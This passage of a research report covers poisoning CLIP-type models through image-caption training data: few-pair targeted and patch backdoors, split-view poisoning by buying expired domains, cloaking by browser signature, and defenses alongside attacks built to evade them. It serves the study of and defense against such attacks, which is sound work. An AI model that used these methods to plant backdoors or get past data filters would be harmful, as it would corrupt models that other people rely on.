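Nobody outside the search companies knows what share of current web spam is blocked at first, since Google does not publish how many spam sites it misses. Spam sites suddenly disappeared after updates in 2022 and 2023, which shows that new defenses removed a good deal of the existing spam, at least in product searches.

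The product searches suggest that the share of spam blocked declines partially and gradually after spammers respond. Dalvi and colleagues' email filter failed completely after the spammer made one round of changes, but that filter was not updated in response. Google changed its ranking eleven times during the study by Bevendorff and colleagues, so they measured a defense that was being updated throughout. A filter that nobody updates would probably do worse.

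Some of a spammer's costs have risen, because a bought link may be worthless and a spam site may have only months to earn back its price. Others have fallen, because software can write a passable article and an account on a large platform needs neither a domain nor incoming links. The GEO network's accounts were useful for only a season or two, but it recruited enough new ones to keep growing. It is unclear whether spam costs more overall than it did ten years ago.

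If Google's figures are right, the average searcher rarely sees spam. People who search for product advice see much more low-quality material, and Bing's users saw more of it than Google's did in 2022 and 2023. The harm from manipulated AI answers is the least certain, because the available studies count citations and brand names rather than purchases. Someone who reads a single AI answer may not notice that a paid article shaped it, whereas a searcher with a list of results can skip a dubious one.

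## Caption data shown to be open to poisoning, 2021 to 2023

Researchers can count web spam because it appears in public search results. Most of what they know about caption poisoning comes from experiments in which they poison their own copy of a dataset, train a model on it and test the model. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis found through such experiments that an attacker needs to plant very few image-caption pairs. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could get such pairs into a dataset after its release.

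### One picture with many captions

In the earlier example of targeted poisoning, the attacker publishes one photograph of a dog, x′, with many captions about basketball. If c stands for a caption, the planted pairs are

P = { (x′, c) : c in the caption set }

Carlini and Terzis built the caption set in two ways. First, they searched the training data for every caption that contained the word "basketball". Some of these captions were misleading, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a rural home, but most fit well enough for the attack to work. Second, they used the 80 phrases that CLIP's developers use to test zero-shot classification, such as "a toy basketball". An attacker who uses this second method has to know in advance how people will query the model.

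The captions have to vary because CLIP has two encoders, and training can adjust either one. If the attacker publishes the dog photograph 50 times with the same caption, training can lower the penalty by moving only the caption's encoding toward the photograph's. The attack would then fail, because the photograph would stay close to other dogs and other phrases about basketballs would stay close to pictures of real basketballs.

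With 50 different captions, the model can improve all 50 pairs at once by moving the photograph's encoding toward those of the captions, which is what the attacker wants. To get the same result from the text side, it would have to move 50 encodings. Each move would also take a basketball caption further from the correctly captioned basketball pictures elsewhere in the data, raising the penalty on those pairs.

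To plant a backdoor, the attacker replaces the single photograph with many different pictures xᵢ and adds the same patch to each:

P = { (xᵢ + patch, c) : c in the caption set }

The patch in these experiments was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard that covered about 0.5% of each 224 × 224 pixel picture.

### How many planted pairs it takes

Carlini and Terzis trained models on captioned web pictures from Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). For each targeted attack, they picked a random photograph and a random wrong label from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. They trained 32 models to measure how often the photograph received the chosen label.

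An attack that planted three image-caption pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions succeeded 40% of the time. Planting 15 pairs among 15 million in YFCC succeeded 20% of the time. Both attacks used one pair in a million, while an earlier attack on models that learn mostly from unlabeled pictures had needed one picture in a thousand. The poisoned models were about as accurate on ordinary pictures as clean ones, so a developer who tested only accuracy would not have detected the poisoning.

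A backdoor takes more poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis put about 300 patched pictures in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the data, and their attack succeeded 50% of the time. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the attack at the same rate and reached 100%. They paired the patched pictures with template captions such as "a photo of a banana", while Carlini and Terzis had used captions from the training data, which may explain part of the difference. On another common type of image encoder, Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and reached 99.8%.

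To test whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison, Carlini and Terzis shrank Conceptual Captions while keeping the number of patched pictures fixed. With 300 patched pictures, the backdoor was as strong among 3 million pairs as among 50,000. With 75, it stayed strong up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. An attacker therefore seems to need a certain number of pictures, above which the size of the dataset matters little, at least up to 3 million pairs.

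They measured the backdoor's strength indirectly in these tests, by how similar two pictures became once both carried the patch, because measuring success rates had already taken nearly 10,000 GPU hours. Two random pictures had a typical similarity of 0.1. When 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, the patch raised this to 0.78, about five standard deviations above normal.

The targeted attacks fit this pattern less well. The attack on YFCC used five times as many pairs as the one on Conceptual Captions but succeeded half as often, so the size of the dataset seems to have made some difference. Each rate comes from only 32 models, so chance could account for much of the gap.

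Three other things changed the strength of a backdoor:

- Patch size. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels did not work and one of 4 × 4 did. Patches larger than 16 × 16 brought no clear improvement.
- Placement. With 75 pictures, the patch had to be in the same corner every time for the model to learn it. With more than 300, random placement worked far better, and the backdoor then responded to the patch anywhere in a picture.
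- Model size. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. Those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did.

The last result is a problem for developers, because a model with more capacity to learn from genuine captions also learns more reliably from planted ones. But all of these models were small, and the attacker could choose both the picture and the caption of every planted pair.

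### Changing the picture behind an address

An attacker who plants image-caption pairs before a dataset exists has to hope that a crawler finds them and the builders' filter keeps them. Carlini and colleagues removed this uncertainty with split-view poisoning. The attacker reads the published list of image addresses for a dataset such as LAION-400M, buys a lapsed domain that appears in it and serves new pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the new pictures with the old captions. The attack is named for the difference between what the builders saw and what later users receive.

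An attacker can buy an expired domain to take over its place in a dataset, much as spammers buy expired domains to inherit their links. LAION's similarity filter does not prevent this, because it compared each caption with the original picture. A user would have to run the filter again after downloading to find pictures that no longer match their captions.

The attacker can't alter the captions or add addresses to the list, but can choose which domains to buy. Suppose the aim is to make a model classify one particular picture as an apple. The attacker searches the list for captions that mention apples and whose pictures are on domains for sale, buys those domains, and replaces the pictures with the chosen one. This produces the same kind of planted set as before, one picture with many varied captions about the wrong thing, except that honest site owners wrote the captions.

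### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centers. They counted a name as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy.

In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the data was on expired domains, which comes to about 2.9 million pictures. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 204,000 pictures. The $60 price of the cheapest 0.01% is for one year, as of July 2023, and works out at about 0.15 cents for each of some 41,000 pictures. Other datasets were similarly exposed:

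| Dataset | Released | Pairs | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
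| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the data, and some of the earliest domains had expired in that time.

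The conference published the work with a note from its reviewers, who objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, including three released after they first made the attack public. The reviewers had a point about novelty, since the attack defeats no existing protection, but an attacker doesn't need a new technique if datasets are published without a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each picture that would let users detect a change.

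### A test on 400 million pairs

Split-view poisoning could have been weaker than the attacks of 2021 because LAION-400M is more than 100 times the size of Conceptual Captions and the attacker has no control over the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack under both conditions by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it.

The researchers chose ten ImageNet labels, including "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of pictures on cheap domains. For each label, they took 1,000 of these picture-caption pairs and replaced all the pictures with a single unrelated one. Each set of 1,000 pictures made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for all ten labels together would have cost no more than $1,000. The trained model gave six of the ten substituted pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

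In the same training run, the researchers carried out a second attack, on the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter uses CLIP to compare a picture with a list of forbidden concepts and blocks the picture if it is too similar to any of them. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 pictures whose captions LAION's index marked as unsafe. With the poisoned model, the filter would have blocked nine of the ten.

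The 60% success rate is a rough figure. If the ten attempts were independent, six successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. All ten pictures also shared one model, because training on 400 million pairs was too expensive to repeat for each. The researchers did not try fewer than 1,000 pictures per target, so the smallest number that works at this scale is unknown. They also did not test a backdoor, which would require serving pictures with a patch from the purchased addresses.

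Even so, the experiment answers the main objection to the 2021 work, that a real attacker can't choose the captions. An attacker doesn't need to write captions when there are millions of existing ones to choose from. Choosing them does raise the price, because each replaced picture in this test would have cost up to 10 cents, compared with 0.15 cents for the cheapest ones in LAION-400M.

### Who still downloads the pictures

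Split-view poisoning affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker has taken over the domains. Some of these datasets were years old by 2022, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether people were still downloading them. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, choosing the three available domains with the most pictures and three others at random. They logged every request for a year from August 2022, and answered requests for pictures with a "not found" error to avoid poisoning anyone's data.

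The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search crawlers and other visitors unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted a dataset as downloaded only if a single network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for pictures in that dataset.

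They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several network addresses or downloaded only a selection, which is how most people use the datasets with billions of pairs. Many of the visitors they counted requested pictures in the order of the published list. That order is random, so these visitors were almost certainly downloading the dataset.

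One browser signature, the name a program sends with each request, accounted for 77% of the traffic. The signature was for Firefox 72, a version from February 2020. The researchers traced it to img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading these datasets, which has that signature written into its code.

An attacker who bought a domain could use the same signature that helped the researchers recognize downloads. The attacker could send the poisoned picture to any visitor with this signature and the original picture to everyone else. This is the simple kind of cloaking, in which a site recognizes a crawler by its name. Somebody who opened the address in an up-to-date browser would see nothing unusual.

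### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks by looking for domains that had changed owners after a dataset's release and now served different pictures, but they found no attacks.

The researchers had the original pictures from Conceptual Captions to compare. Among domains with more than ten pictures in the dataset, only one had both changed hands and begun to serve visibly different pictures. It belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement for every request. An exact comparison of the files found two more candidates, but their original owners had let the registration lapse temporarily and saved the pictures in a new format.

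LAION-400M was harder to check because so much of it had changed. The researchers did not have the original pictures, so they compared CLIP's encodings of those pictures with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none appeared malicious.

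This makes a large, careless attack on either dataset before August 2022 unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a small one. If ten malicious domains had been randomly distributed among the 4.2 million, a random sample of 3,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any. An attacker who wanted many pictures cheaply would buy domains with a lot of pictures, and those were more likely to be among the 700. But three image-caption pairs were sometimes enough for an attack in the experiments of 2021, and a domain with three pictures in Conceptual Captions was too small for the check to include.

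The search could also have missed several kinds of attack altogether:

- Pairs that were malicious from the start. If an attacker published a picture with a false caption before the dataset's builders came by, nothing has changed since and the domain has not been sold.
- Changes by someone who did not buy the domain, such as a hacker or the site's own owner.
- Pictures altered so slightly that their CLIP encoding hardly moved.
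- Cloaking. A server could have sent the researchers the original picture if their request did not look like a dataset download.
- Attacks on private datasets, which outsiders can't inspect, and attacks after August 2022. The researchers' own publication made the method widely known in 2023.

### Reported cases since 2023

There still appears to be no public report of a confirmed malicious attack on image-caption data. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalog from the Japanese government's AI safety institute (AISI Japan), cites research papers for its entries on data poisoning and names no real victim. The institute compiled the catalog largely from academic literature, so it could easily have missed an incident that a company did not disclose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a U.S. government research program on backdoors,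 still describes the poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

Security agencies have issued warnings without waiting for a case of poisoning. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn that users can't assume web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. They advise anyone who uses such data to check it before training and to ask suppliers to formally certify that it contains no known compromised material.

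Some people openly try to sabotage training data. The known campaigns target text or code, except for those by artists who alter their own pictures to disrupt image generators. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that started in January 2026, whose members want to damage AI models because they consider them a threat to humanity. The project supplies links to faulty code, and site owners can hide these links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. Nobody has published evidence that the project has affected a model.

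A Reddit group called r/poison reached 46,000 followers within eight months. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), misinformation groups like it once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But the summary drew on pages retrieved during the search, as did the AI answers that cited paid articles in China, so the case does not show that false posts changed what a model learned in training.

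Old spam channels could carry poison into training data as well. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions that attackers may use SEO to make sure that crawlers pick up planted pages, though it gives no example of anyone doing so. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment spam. They wanted to know how often a planted comment would end up in the text used to train a language model, and multiplied three shares:

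- 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl had a comment section.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language, quality and repetition.

The product is about 0.13%, which is small but twice the share of documents that come from Wikipedia in Dolma 3, a large public training set. Earlier research had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a language model. To get that many into the finished data, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which spammers' software could do. Poison in automated advertisements would not get through, because their text isn't in the part of the page that crawlers save.

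Graf and colleagues simulated all of this on saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites, where moderators or spam filters might have removed some of the comments. Their filters judge text, so the 5.5% figure can't be applied to captions. Their models learned to favor whichever company the planted comments praised, but later training on clean conversations removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. The larger model therefore recovered better here, although in the CLIP experiments larger models were easier to poison.

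The closest thing to a backdoor in real caption data seems to have been an accident. In 2025 Huang and colleagues ranked the pictures in Conceptual Captions by how unusual their encodings were and checked the most unusual ones by hand. They found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, about 0.03% of the dataset, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". That is about three times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor.

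To test whether models had learned it, Huang and colleagues used a program that searches for a pattern to steer any picture toward one chosen description. The pattern it found for the birthday cake worked on 92% of test pictures with their own model. A pattern found in the same way worked on 99% with a model from the open-source project OpenCLIP, which was trained on a larger collection called Conceptual 12M. Because the program optimizes the pattern, these rates don't measure how often one of the original cake pictures would have had the same effect. Nobody appears to have planted the pictures, but they had been in a widely used public dataset since 2018, and researchers noticed the possible backdoor only about seven years later.

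## Filters for caption data and attacks built to pass them, 2023 to 2026

When Carlini and colleagues poisoned their copy of LAION-400M, nothing in the dataset or training was designed to stop them. Since 2023, researchers have proposed defenses for every stage between the web page and the trained model, and some have built attacks designed to evade those defenses. Because these researchers plant the poisoned pairs themselves, they can measure a filter's recall, which nobody outside the search companies can do for web spam.

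### Duplicates and mismatched pairs

Dataset builders adopted duplicate removal and CLIP-score filtering to improve data quality, not security. An attacker can defeat duplicate removal by adding faint noise to each copy of a picture, and Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) note in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that such changes do not make the attack less successful.

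CLIP-score filtering removes pairs whose image and caption match poorly. It looks more promising as a defense because the attacks of 2021 used captions that did not fit their pictures. How well it works depends on which model computes the scores.

Yang and colleagues considered a developer who has no trustworthy CLIP model and must filter the data with the one being trained. They trained a model on a million pairs and used it to score the pairs after the first pass through the data, when planted and honest pairs differed most. They set the cut-off using their knowledge of which pairs were planted, an advantage no real developer would have. A cut-off that removed 75% of the planted pairs also removed 15.7% of the honest ones when 0.005% of the data was poisoned, 44.3% when 0.01% was, and 98.3% when 0.1% was. Even at the lowest rate, the model trained on the filtered data gave more than half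 of the targeted photographs the attacker's label, compared with 94% without the filter.

A finished CLIP model does much better against the same kinds of attack. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP-score filtering on 19 attacks. It removed every planted pair in a targeted attack and 97% of those in a patch backdoor, while discarding less than 5% of the clean pairs. However, its average recall across all 19 attacks was only 36.5%.

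Many of the newer attacks use captions that fit their pictures, so filters that look for mismatches catch few of them. One such filter removed 1.1% of the pairs planted by C² Attack, which manipulates concepts, and 5.1% of the clean pairs, so the share of poison in the data rose slightly. A planted pair that scores as well as a clean one is just as likely to survive any cut-off, even LAION's much stricter ones, which discarded about nine in ten candidates.

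OpenAI's CLIP model is public and the LAION team published its cut-offs, so an attacker can also compute an image-caption pair's score and compare it with the cut-off before putting the pair online.

### Hashes for the pictures

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defense against split-view poisoning when they published the attack. For each picture, the dataset's builders compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish it next to the picture's address. A user who later downloads a picture from that address computes its hash and discards the picture if the two hashes differ.

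Six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, now publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool used for most of the downloads they had observed. The check is optional and may go unused. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found only one that verified them.

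Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. The researchers compared the original Conceptual Captions pictures from 2018 with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still available. Site owners often resize or crop a picture, save it in another format, or replace it with a sharper version, all of which change the hash.

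A perceptual hash, which describes roughly what a picture looks like, would lose less data because a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value as the original. But an attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting a malicious picture until its hash matches that of the picture it replaces. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier research in which such hashes were fooled, and conclude that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

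Exact hashing is the only one of these defenses that its makers call perfect, and they claim this only for split-view poisoning. If an image-caption pair was already malicious when the dataset's builders found it, the malicious picture will pass the hash check. New crawls of the web have no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept a pair only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on many sites. This rule would also exclude legitimate pictures that appear on only one site.

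### Training methods that resist poison

Other researchers accept that some poison will get through and try to keep the model from learning it. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, describe a way to repair a model after training. A backdoor connects a patch in the pictures with a word in the captions, so it depends on the link between CLIP's two encoders. CleanCLIP continues the training on 100,000 clean pairs with a penalty that has two parts:

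L = λ₁ · L(image and caption) + λ₂ · L(item and altered copy)

The first part of the training objective is CLIP's usual matching of images to captions. The second trains the image encoder to match each picture with an altered copy of itself, and the text encoder to do the same with captions. Neither encoder uses the other in this second part, so it weakens false links between images and captions. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two parts. With only the first part, a patch backdoor still worked 99.8% of the time. Using only the second reduced that to 0.9%, but the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19% to 13%.

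The repair depends on having enough clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor still worked 53% of the time. When Bansal and colleagues trained on the poisoned data with the same two-part penalty from the start, the backdoor worked 91% of the time.

RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, works during training and needs no clean data. It keeps a changing pool of captions from the dataset. On every third pass through the data, it replaces each picture's caption with the one in the pool that best matches the picture. A picture of a dog usually gets a caption about dogs, even if an attacker had captioned it as a basketball, so the model usually doesn't train on the false pairing during those passes. The method also makes random changes to pictures and captions.

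The same three researchers followed it with SafeCLIP, described in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024). SafeCLIP first trains the two encoders separately for five passes, so that similar pictures group together and so do similar captions. After one cautious pass of normal CLIP training, it sorts the pairs into a safe set and a risky set by how closely each picture matches its caption. The model then learns which captions go with which pictures only from the safe pairs. The risky pairs are still used to train each encoder separately, and the safe set grows a little with every pass. In a test on a million pairs, the first safe set contained about 11% of the data, and less than 0.0004% of that set was poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the whole dataset.

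OTCCLIP also replaces captions from a pool but compares them with pictures in more detail. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, divide the picture into regions and the caption into words or parts of words. They then use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from several sources to several destinations. If C(u, v) measures how poorly region u fits word v, and T(u, v) is the amount of weight that moves from u to v, the method looks for the T that minimizes

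Σ T(u, v) · C(u, v)

A lower total means the caption fits the picture better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes more computing than comparing one overall score per pair, which could be a problem for very large datasets.

The table shows each method's results as its developers reported them. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures that the model classifies correctly without further training.

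| Defense | Training data | Attack | Success without defense | Success with defense | Accuracy without and with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 3 million pairs | Patch backdoor | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.1%, 18.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 400 million pairs, then 500,000 with poison | Patch backdoor | 94.6% | 17% | 58.4%, 57.0% |
| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | Targeted | 93.8% | 12.5% | 9.6%, 6.6% |
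| RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | Patch backdoor | 78% | 0% | 9.6%, 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million pairs | Targeted | 93.8% | 0% | 19.4%, 18.2% |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million pairs | Patch backdoor | 100% | 0% | 19.4%, 18.2% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million pairs | Targeted | 93.8% | 0% | 9.6%, 10.5% |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million pairs | Patch backdoor | 93.3% | 0% | 9.6%, 10.5% |

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, which is why their accuracy is so low. Only the second row has a model of realistic size. There, Bansal and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's finished CLIP model by training it further with 1,500 planted pairs, and then repaired it. None of the methods that work during training was tested on more than 3 million pairs, less than 1% of the size of LAION-400M. The success rates for targeted attacks are also coarse, because the RoCLIP and SafeCLIP tests used 16 photographs each. RoCLIP's 12.5% means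 two photographs.

OTCCLIP appears to improve accuracy, but this may be partly due to longer training. Zhang and colleagues' figures for an undefended model are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, whose models were trained for 24 passes through the data, compared with 32 for OTCCLIP.

Defenses did worse when other researchers tested them. Yang and colleagues had reported that RoCLIP stopped every targeted attack with 0.5% of a million pairs poisoned, if it replaced captions on every second pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues found that 56% of attacks on RoCLIP succeeded at the same poisoning rate. They also found that 6% succeeded against SafeCLIP, whose developers had reported 0% at one-tenth of that poisoning rate. No attacker had adapted to either defense in these tests, so a new implementation and different settings were enough to make the defenses less effective.

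### Attacks on the new training methods

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, attacked three of these defenses by choosing better captions. Earlier attackers used any caption that named the target. But a caption about a basketball hoop on a rural home also describes a house, which draws the photograph toward the wrong texts. *ToxicTextCLIP* favors captions whose other words also suit the target, and uses a text generator to write more of them.

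The researchers trained models on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and tried to make each model misread 24 photographs.

| Defense | Success of an earlier attack | Success of ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% |

Each defense still prevented some attacks, but ToxicTextCLIP did better against all three defenses than the earlier attack did against none. The middle column is a further sign that published results for these defenses are too favorable, because even the earlier attack succeeded against SafeCLIP a quarter of the time. (The 64.2% must be an average or a misprint, since no whole number of photographs out of 24 gives that figure.)

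Yao and colleagues also built backdoors with a trigger in the text. When a query to a picture collection contains a certain sentence, the search returns a picture of a boat, whatever else the query describes. A boat was the top result for 98.7% of such queries without a defense, 91.2% with RoCLIP, 86.6% with CleanCLIP and 61.0% with SafeCLIP.

A filter for clumsy or unnatural text would not help much. The planted captions had an average perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model, so such a filter would tend to remove the original captions first.

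Two papers from 2024 use the name BadCLIP for attacks that optimize the trigger instead of using an arbitrary patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, both assume an attacker who can interfere with the training process. Someone who only plants image-caption pairs on web pages can't do that, so the two papers' results provide little evidence about caption poisoning. *BadCLIP++* (2026) considers both an attacker who can only add pairs to the training data and one who controls the training and publishes the poisoned model for others to download.

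*BadCLIP++* reports almost complete success against 19 defenses with 0.3% of the data poisoned, 30 times the share that Carlini and Terzis used for their patch backdoor. In LAION-400M, 0.3% would be about 1.2 million pictures, or roughly two-fifths of the dataset's pictures that were on expired domains in 2022. An attack that passes more defenses may therefore cost much more.

ToxicTextCLIP's developers assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model or its training, and they did not adjust the captions to each defense, so it was not an adaptive attack in the strict sense. The adaptive tests by the defenses' own developers were narrow. Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on 100,000 pairs against an attacker who chose categories that look alike, such as dogs and cats, so that the false captions were nearly right. They tested SafeCLIP on a million pairs against an attacker who put patches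 on correctly captioned pictures to corrupt the image encoder while it trained separately. Both defenses held, but neither attacker searched for the changes that would most damage the defense, whereas the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model does.

### Looking for patterns across a dataset

A filter can look for signs that many pairs belong together, rather than judging each pair separately. Huang and colleagues found that a poisoned CLIP model places backdoored pictures in regions with unusually few other examples. Standard outlier detection methods found these pictures easily, while existing backdoor detectors failed. This method requires a developer to first train a model on the suspect data.

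TraceGuard works before training. Li and colleagues reason that an attacker can disguise individual pairs but still needs them to push the model in the same direction, which should leave a pattern in the dataset. They use a public CLIP model to encode every picture and text, then compute six measures. One of them, for a pair i, is

S(i) = (1/k) · Σ similarity(text i, text j)

The sum runs over the k pictures j that look most like picture i, with k = 10. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about basketball, the ten most similar pictures will mostly have captions about dogs, so S(i) is low. Another measure is how common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the whole dataset. A third tests whether deleting phrases from the caption makes it fit the similar pictures better.

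Unpoisoned pairs can look odd by any single measure, so TraceGuard ranks all pairs in five ways, based on the six measures, and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. The number it removes depends on how sharply these pairs stand out from the rest. It then uses shared phrases to find related pairs that it missed.

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with CLIP-score filtering and VDC, a filter that uses vision-language models to check whether a picture matches its text. The table shows the share of planted pairs that each method removed in some of the 19 attacks. Shadowcast targets models that answer questions about pictures.

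| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 100% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 18.3% | 99.6% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Average of 19 attacks | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Honest pairs removed, average | 4.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

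A baseline called Detect-CLIP, apparently Huang and colleagues' method, had an average recall of only 7.4%. Huang and colleagues looked for gaps in the encodings of a model that had already learned the backdoor. If Li and colleagues ran Detect-CLIP on encodings from a clean public model, as they did for TraceGuard, those encodings may not have had the gaps.

ToxicTextCLIP also shows that a filter's recall can be a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the planted pairs, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after training, compared with 93.1% without the filter. In a separate experiment, the attack succeeded 79% of the time when the researchers removed only the pairs TraceGuard had detected, and 1.6% when they removed every planted pair.

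Li and colleagues then tested TraceGuard against an adaptive attacker, who knew exactly how it worked and could change the pictures, the wording or both. The results varied by attack. With BadCLIP++, changing the wording alone did not help the attacker. Changing both cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success on an undefended model from 87% to 8%.

Another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, lost much less of its effectiveness when disguised. The original version succeeded about 31% of the time without a filter and 1.6% of the time after filtering with TraceGuard. When the attacker alternated between two wordings, TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack's success after filtering rose to 16.5%. This fairly simple change recovered about half of the success lost to filtering.

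TraceGuard has a more basic weakness, which is that it can miss attacks at low poison rates. When Li and colleagues varied the number of BadCLIP++ pairs, it missed the attack at all four rates they tried below 5%. In LAION-400M, 5% would be about 20 million pairs, far more than anyone is likely to plant. TraceGuard did find the targeted and patch attacks at the rates their inventors or official software used, so the problem may not affect every attack. It also discarded 5 to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture, and data scraped from the whole web is such a mixture. The researchers timed its main steps on at most about 600,000 examples.

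New defenses were still appearing in late 2026. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) examines regions of a picture and is meant for people without access to a model's inner workings. *GARD* (2026) uses gradients, the signals used to adjust a model during training.

### Captions written by software

Developers can also replace the text that strangers supply with detailed captions written by a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) presents this as normal practice for current image generators, which learn from millions of pictures from the internet. It is less clear how far the practice has spread to CLIP-type models, and the captions in the LAION datasets are still scraped alt text.

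Generated captions take away the attacker's control of the text. Search engines did something similar when they stopped reading the keywords meta tag. Generated captions should also weaken split-view poisoning. If a developer downloads the pictures before captioning them, a picture of a dog at an address once listed as an apple gets a caption about a dog. Ordinary patch backdoors should also work less well, because the captioning model will describe the picture instead of repeating the attacker's chosen label.

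Some attacks, however, do not need a false caption. In one test, Bansal and colleagues put a patch on 1,500 pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas and left the captions unchanged. The trained model then classified 84% of other pictures with the patch as bananas. A captioning model would probably mention the bananas too, so generated captions might not prevent this attack. The attack is also hard for filters to detect. A method that found 65% of the pairs in an ordinary patch backdoor found only 3 of these 1,500.

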